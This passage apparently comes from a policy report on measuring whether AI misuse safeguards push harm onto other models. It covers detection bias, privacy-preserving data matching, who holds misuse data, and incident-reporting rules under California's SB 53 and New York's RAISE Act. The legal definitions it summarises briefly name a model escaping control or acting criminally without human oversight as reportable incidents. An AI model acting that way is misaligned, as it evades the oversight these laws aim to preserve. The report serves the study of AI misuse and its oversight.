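The largest gap in these measurements is private use of open-weight models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports more than 3 million downloads a month of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from the website Hugging Face alone. Nobody can tell from a download how the person used the model, and one copy can serve many people.

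If researchers can't see this misuse, the quotient will make the safeguard look more effective than it is. In the example above, suppose they could detect only half the misuse on other models. True misuse there would have risen by 100, from 200 to 300, while misuse on the guarded model fell by only 80. The quotient would be −1.25, and total harm would fall only if *r* were below 0.8. The safest remedy is to count harm where it reaches a victim.

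Better detection can make a safeguard look less effective than it is. Companies often improve their monitoring and their filters at the same time. If misuse fell from 400 cases to 200 while the share that the company detected rose from 50% to 90%, it would record a fall from 200 cases to 180, which is 10% instead of 50%. To avoid this error, the company could keep its old detector running beside the new one for a few months and compare the old detector's counts from before and after the change.

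Catastrophes are too rare for researchers to judge a safeguard by counting them. Suppose misuse has a 1% chance of causing one each year and a safeguard cuts this to 0.5%. The chance of a decade without a catastrophe would be about 90% without the safeguard and 95% with it, so researchers would learn almost nothing from ten years without one. They have to rely instead on trials and on earlier signs, such as attempts to buy dangerous materials or plots that police uncover.

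Privacy limits how closely anyone should follow individuals. Most requests that a filter flags may be harmless, so companies that exchanged lists of flagged users would spread suspicion about innocent people. An independent body could match scrambled identifiers from several companies and publish only totals, such as the number of banned users who appeared at another company. The drug researchers took similar precautions. McNaughton and colleagues kept no identifying information about the people who wrote the posts, and Janoff and colleagues planned to keep death records only for members of the health system. But misusers who use false details would escape the matching, so the totals would understate how many switched.

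### Who holds the data and what they have to report

No single organisation has all the data these studies need.

| Holder | What it knows | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Requests, refusals, bans and the dates of safeguard changes | What people do elsewhere |
| Download sites and companies that rent out chips | Downloads or customer accounts | What people do with a model |
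| Police, banks and abuse hotlines | Victims' reports and losses | Which model the offender used, if any |
| Government testing institutes | How hard a safeguard is to defeat | How real misusers respond to it |

The AI companies hold the most useful records, but their published threat reports describe only selected cases. State laws now require some reporting to governments, though legislators wrote those laws to warn officials of serious incidents, not to measure ordinary misuse.

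California's SB 53 requires developers of the most heavily trained models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, the public can also report incidents. Misuse counts as a critical safety incident mainly if it causes a catastrophe, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acted in certain criminal ways without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control.

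Most of the misuse in the examples above would fall outside this definition. A company would not have to report a scam network, a thousand separate deepfakes, or a jailbreak that hurt nobody. Even a very costly cyberattack might not qualify if a human closely directed the model.

The reports companies do file are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) must publish an annual summary that combines them and removes names. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the threshold for harm is high and that it is uncertain whether the public will see company reports. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains that large developers must also send the office a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using their own models internally. Those summaries don't cover customers'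 use of the models.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the act uses California's definition of catastrophic risk but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. These reports are also confidential, and the first annual summary isn't due until 2028. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that a new state office had opened registration for large developers and that the attorney general was setting up an enforcement team. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three states, says Illinois has also passed a law that includes incident reporting.

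New York may share its incident reports with other governments. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes doing this through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. Sharing could help officials notice that the same group had misused several companies' models, which no company can easily see alone, but only if the incidents were serious enough to report.

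Governments would need more regular data to measure displacement. Each month, companies could report how many cases of each kind of misuse they detected, along with the dates of any changes to their safeguards or detection methods. A public body could combine those totals with victims' reports of fraud and abuse to calculate a displacement quotient without reading anyone's conversations.
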